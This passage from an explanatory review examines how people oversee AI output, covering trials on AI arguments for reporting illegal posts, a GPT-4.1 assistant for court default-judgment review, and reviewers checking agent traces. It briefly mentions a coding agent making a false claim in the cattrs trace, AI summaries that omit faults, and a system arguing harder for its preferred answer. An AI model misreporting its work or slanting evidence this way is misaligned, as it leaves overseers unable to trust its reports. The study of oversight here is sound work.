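Another approach replaces the verdict with arguments for and against several answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reports of illegal social media posts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users who report a post have to explain why it is illegal. The experiment split 450 participants in Germany into three equal groups. Each participant looked through 12 posts and had to choose which German legal provision applied to each of the two illegal ones. One group saw a provision recommended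 by an AI, with a short reason. Another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected, and the third had no AI help. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
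| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, the arguments were still for the wrong provision, but people resisted them far more often than they resisted a plain recommendation. The advantage of arguments over a plain recommendation was largest when the wrong provision was close to the right one. When the wrong provision was irrelevant, people noticed the error more often with either kind of help.

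If these rates held at other levels of AI accuracy, people would do better with a single recommendation once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the difference in people's accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance.

Sekwenz and colleagues also had trained annotators rate the reasons participants wrote, which were no better with the balanced arguments than with a recommendation or no AI help. So people may have chosen better without understanding the law any better. Perhaps removing the highlighted answer stopped them from accepting it automatically, which would mean that they changed how much weight they gave the AI. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't record their beliefs before and after reading. In Google DeepMind's experiment, arguments for both answers brought no such benefit over quotations, so the result may depend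 on the task.

### Pointing court reviewers to the right page

Sometimes reviewers only need to be told where to look. Code reviewers were better at finding an unsafe password method when they were asked to focus on security, and investors reacted sooner when a company's report pointed out what had changed since the previous year. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that shows courts where to look.

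If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a *default judgment*, a ruling in its favour without a contested hearing. The court still has to check the paperwork. In Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes per case to verify over a dozen legal requirements, and the files in a study by Worledge and colleagues averaged about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award.

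The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, marks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence. Software looks up every quotation in the case file and discards any it can't find. The reviewer can then open the original page with the passage highlighted.

In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed up to 12 cases each, for at most ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, and students took 26% less time. The time savings tended to be largest for requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, as we would expect if the assistant saved students the search.

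Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students with the assistant made about 90 mistakes, compared with 165 in the other group. Missed defects fell only from 22 to 14. An overseer whose job is to catch errors therefore gains much less than the overall accuracy suggests.

When the assistant was wrong, students usually caught the mistake. They judged these points correctly slightly less often than students without the assistant, so there was some over-reliance, but they gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although this wasn't statistically significant.

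The assistant supplied verdicts and quotations together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. A group given only quotations would have made that clearer. The website recorded decisions, time and confidence, so we don't know whether students who accepted a wrong recommendation had read the quoted passage.

In a random sample of 92 requests, the real court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Students without the AI assistant rejected 8 of the 11 cases with such defects, and students with it rejected 9. The students had more time than court staff, recent training and an explicit checklist, but they also knew they were in a study of case review. Still, the time, training and checklist may have helped more than the AI did with the most serious defects.

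### Higher stakes and shared reading

Extra time helps only if people have a reason to use it. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and the higher pay reduced over-reliance. But bonuses didn't reduce over-reliance among the fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind or significantly change how radiologists used an AI's predictions.

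These results may differ because extra effort helps more in one task than in the other. Someone who traces a maze for another minute will probably find the exit, but a radiologist who tries harder still doesn't know how much of the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw. Pay should therefore work best when people can interpret the evidence but haven't made the effort. In the maze study, highlighting the path had a larger estimated effect than the fifty-fold bonus, so making evidence easier to check may also be cheaper than paying people more.

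An organisation can instead divide a trace among several reviewers so that each has less work. It then has to decide how to combine their judgements, and a majority vote can discard the one piece of evidence that matters.

Suppose four reviewers each read a quarter of the trace in the worked example, and any fault is equally likely to be in any quarter. One finds a fault and puts the probability that the change is good at 0.26. The other three find nothing and put it at 0.89. If they vote, they approve the change by three to one. If they average their probabilities, they get 0.73, which is also above the approval threshold of two thirds. The right answer is 0.26, because the three clean quarters don't make the fault any less serious. Each reviewer has reasoned correctly, but the group has underweighted the evidence. It would be better to send the change back whenever any reviewer finds a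 fault this serious.

When reviewers divide the reading, they can also all miss a fault. In the cattrs case, the agent made a false claim about hooks at step 8, but a reviewer had to read the code as well to see that it was false. If one person reads the claim and another reads the code, neither may notice the contradiction.

### Who chooses what to leave out

Nearly all of these remedies require someone to have already selected the important evidence. In an experiment about an aquarium ticket or a debt claim, a person can do that in advance. At work, an AI will usually do it, and the overseer then has to trust that selection too. A participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that an agent's citations force the reader to follow the agent's own path. Jarmak (2026) similarly points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can seem ineffective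 because the interface hid the evidence they needed.

In the worked example, how far a clean summary should raise a reviewer's confidence depends on who wrote it. Suppose an AI reads each trace and reports 90% of the faults in it. If it reports no faults, the probability that the change is good should rise from 0.86 to 0.97. If the AI reports only 30% of the faults, perhaps because it shares the misunderstanding that caused them, the same clean report should raise the probability only to 0.90, and a reviewer can't tell from the report which case applies.

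Researchers have proposed several safeguards, but have mostly tested them as parts of larger packages.

- **Exact quotations.** The court assistant discards quotations that aren't in the file. This prevents invented evidence, but a genuine quotation can still mislead if the AI leaves out the next paragraph.
- **Links to the full record.** All 12 participants used the full trace at some point in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study. They still missed 11 of 24 errors.
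- **Gaps and assumptions.** The same interface marked requirements as met, contradicted or unknown, and listed the agent's assumptions. Participants liked this, but the marks were only as reliable as the agent's account.
- **Opposing arguments.** Sekwenz and colleagues found that these reduce over-reliance compared with a single recommendation. One system supplied the arguments on both sides, however, and it made a stronger case for its preferred answer.

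Neither the court trial nor the trace studies varied who selected the evidence. A test could compare how many errors reviewers catch using a checklist based on the agent's own account with how many they catch using one from a separate system that has read the same trace.

Organisations can also check summaries against the original record. If reviewers read one randomly chosen trace in 20 in full, they will have read 20 traces after 400 changes. If the summaries omit a serious fault in 10% of traces, and reviewers recognise such faults when they read them, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one omission by then. They have little chance of finding rarer omissions this way, and they have to do the reading that the summaries were meant to save.

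### A trial that holds the strength of evidence fixed

To learn whether people underweight evidence because it is hard to interpret, researchers need to give them the same fact in an easy and a hard form. The maze experiment did this but didn't measure people's beliefs. The retraction experiment did measure them, but it used coloured balls. A trial could give working developers the same fact in both forms and measure their beliefs.

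Each developer would review a series of small AI-written changes that had passed their tests. The researchers would know which changes were good. An automatic checker would report a fault in 90% of the bad changes and 5% of the good ones. The developers would learn these rates, and the share of good changes, during practice with feedback. For each change, a computer would randomly present the checker's result in either an easy form, a single sentence, or a hard form, several pages of raw output from which a competent developer could work out the same result.

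A reported fault would then divide the odds that a change is good by 18 in either form. The rest of the raw output would have to look the same for good and bad changes, or it would add evidence of its own. Experts with unlimited time should be able to recover the result from the hard form almost every time. The developers wouldn't see the code, because nobody could say exactly how strong the evidence it provided was. Leaving it out would make the task less realistic, but a second trial could add the code once the first had shown whether there was an effect.

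For some changes, the checker should be less reliable, so that a reported fault divides the odds by only 3. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people underreact to strong evidence even when it is easy to read. Without the weaker checker, researchers might mistake that underreaction for an effect of difficulty.

Developers could choose whether to open the checker's result for half of the changes, and would have to open it for the rest. The software would log what they opened and for how long. Developers would state the probability that the change was good before and after, and would earn more for accurate probabilities. They would also say what the checker had found and how sure they were that they had read it correctly.

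Finally, the researchers would tell them in one sentence what the checker had found and ask for the probability once more. Suppose a developer starts at 0.86, drops to 0.73 after working through pages of output that report a fault, and drops to 0.35 after the one-sentence summary. The second drop is a reasonable response to new information if the developer had misread the output or been unsure of it. But if they had already named the fault and been certain of it, the summary told them nothing new, and the second drop would show that they had given the fault too little weight when they had to find it in the output.

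Developers who can read the hard form may also be better at judging probabilities, so the main comparison should be between the weights each developer gives to the two forms. If the difference between those weights has a standard deviation of 0.8 across developers, a study of about 125 developers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2. To find out how much of the neglect is a choice, the researchers could also multiply the rewards and penalties by ten for a random half of the developers and see whether that half opens more of the raw output than the others.
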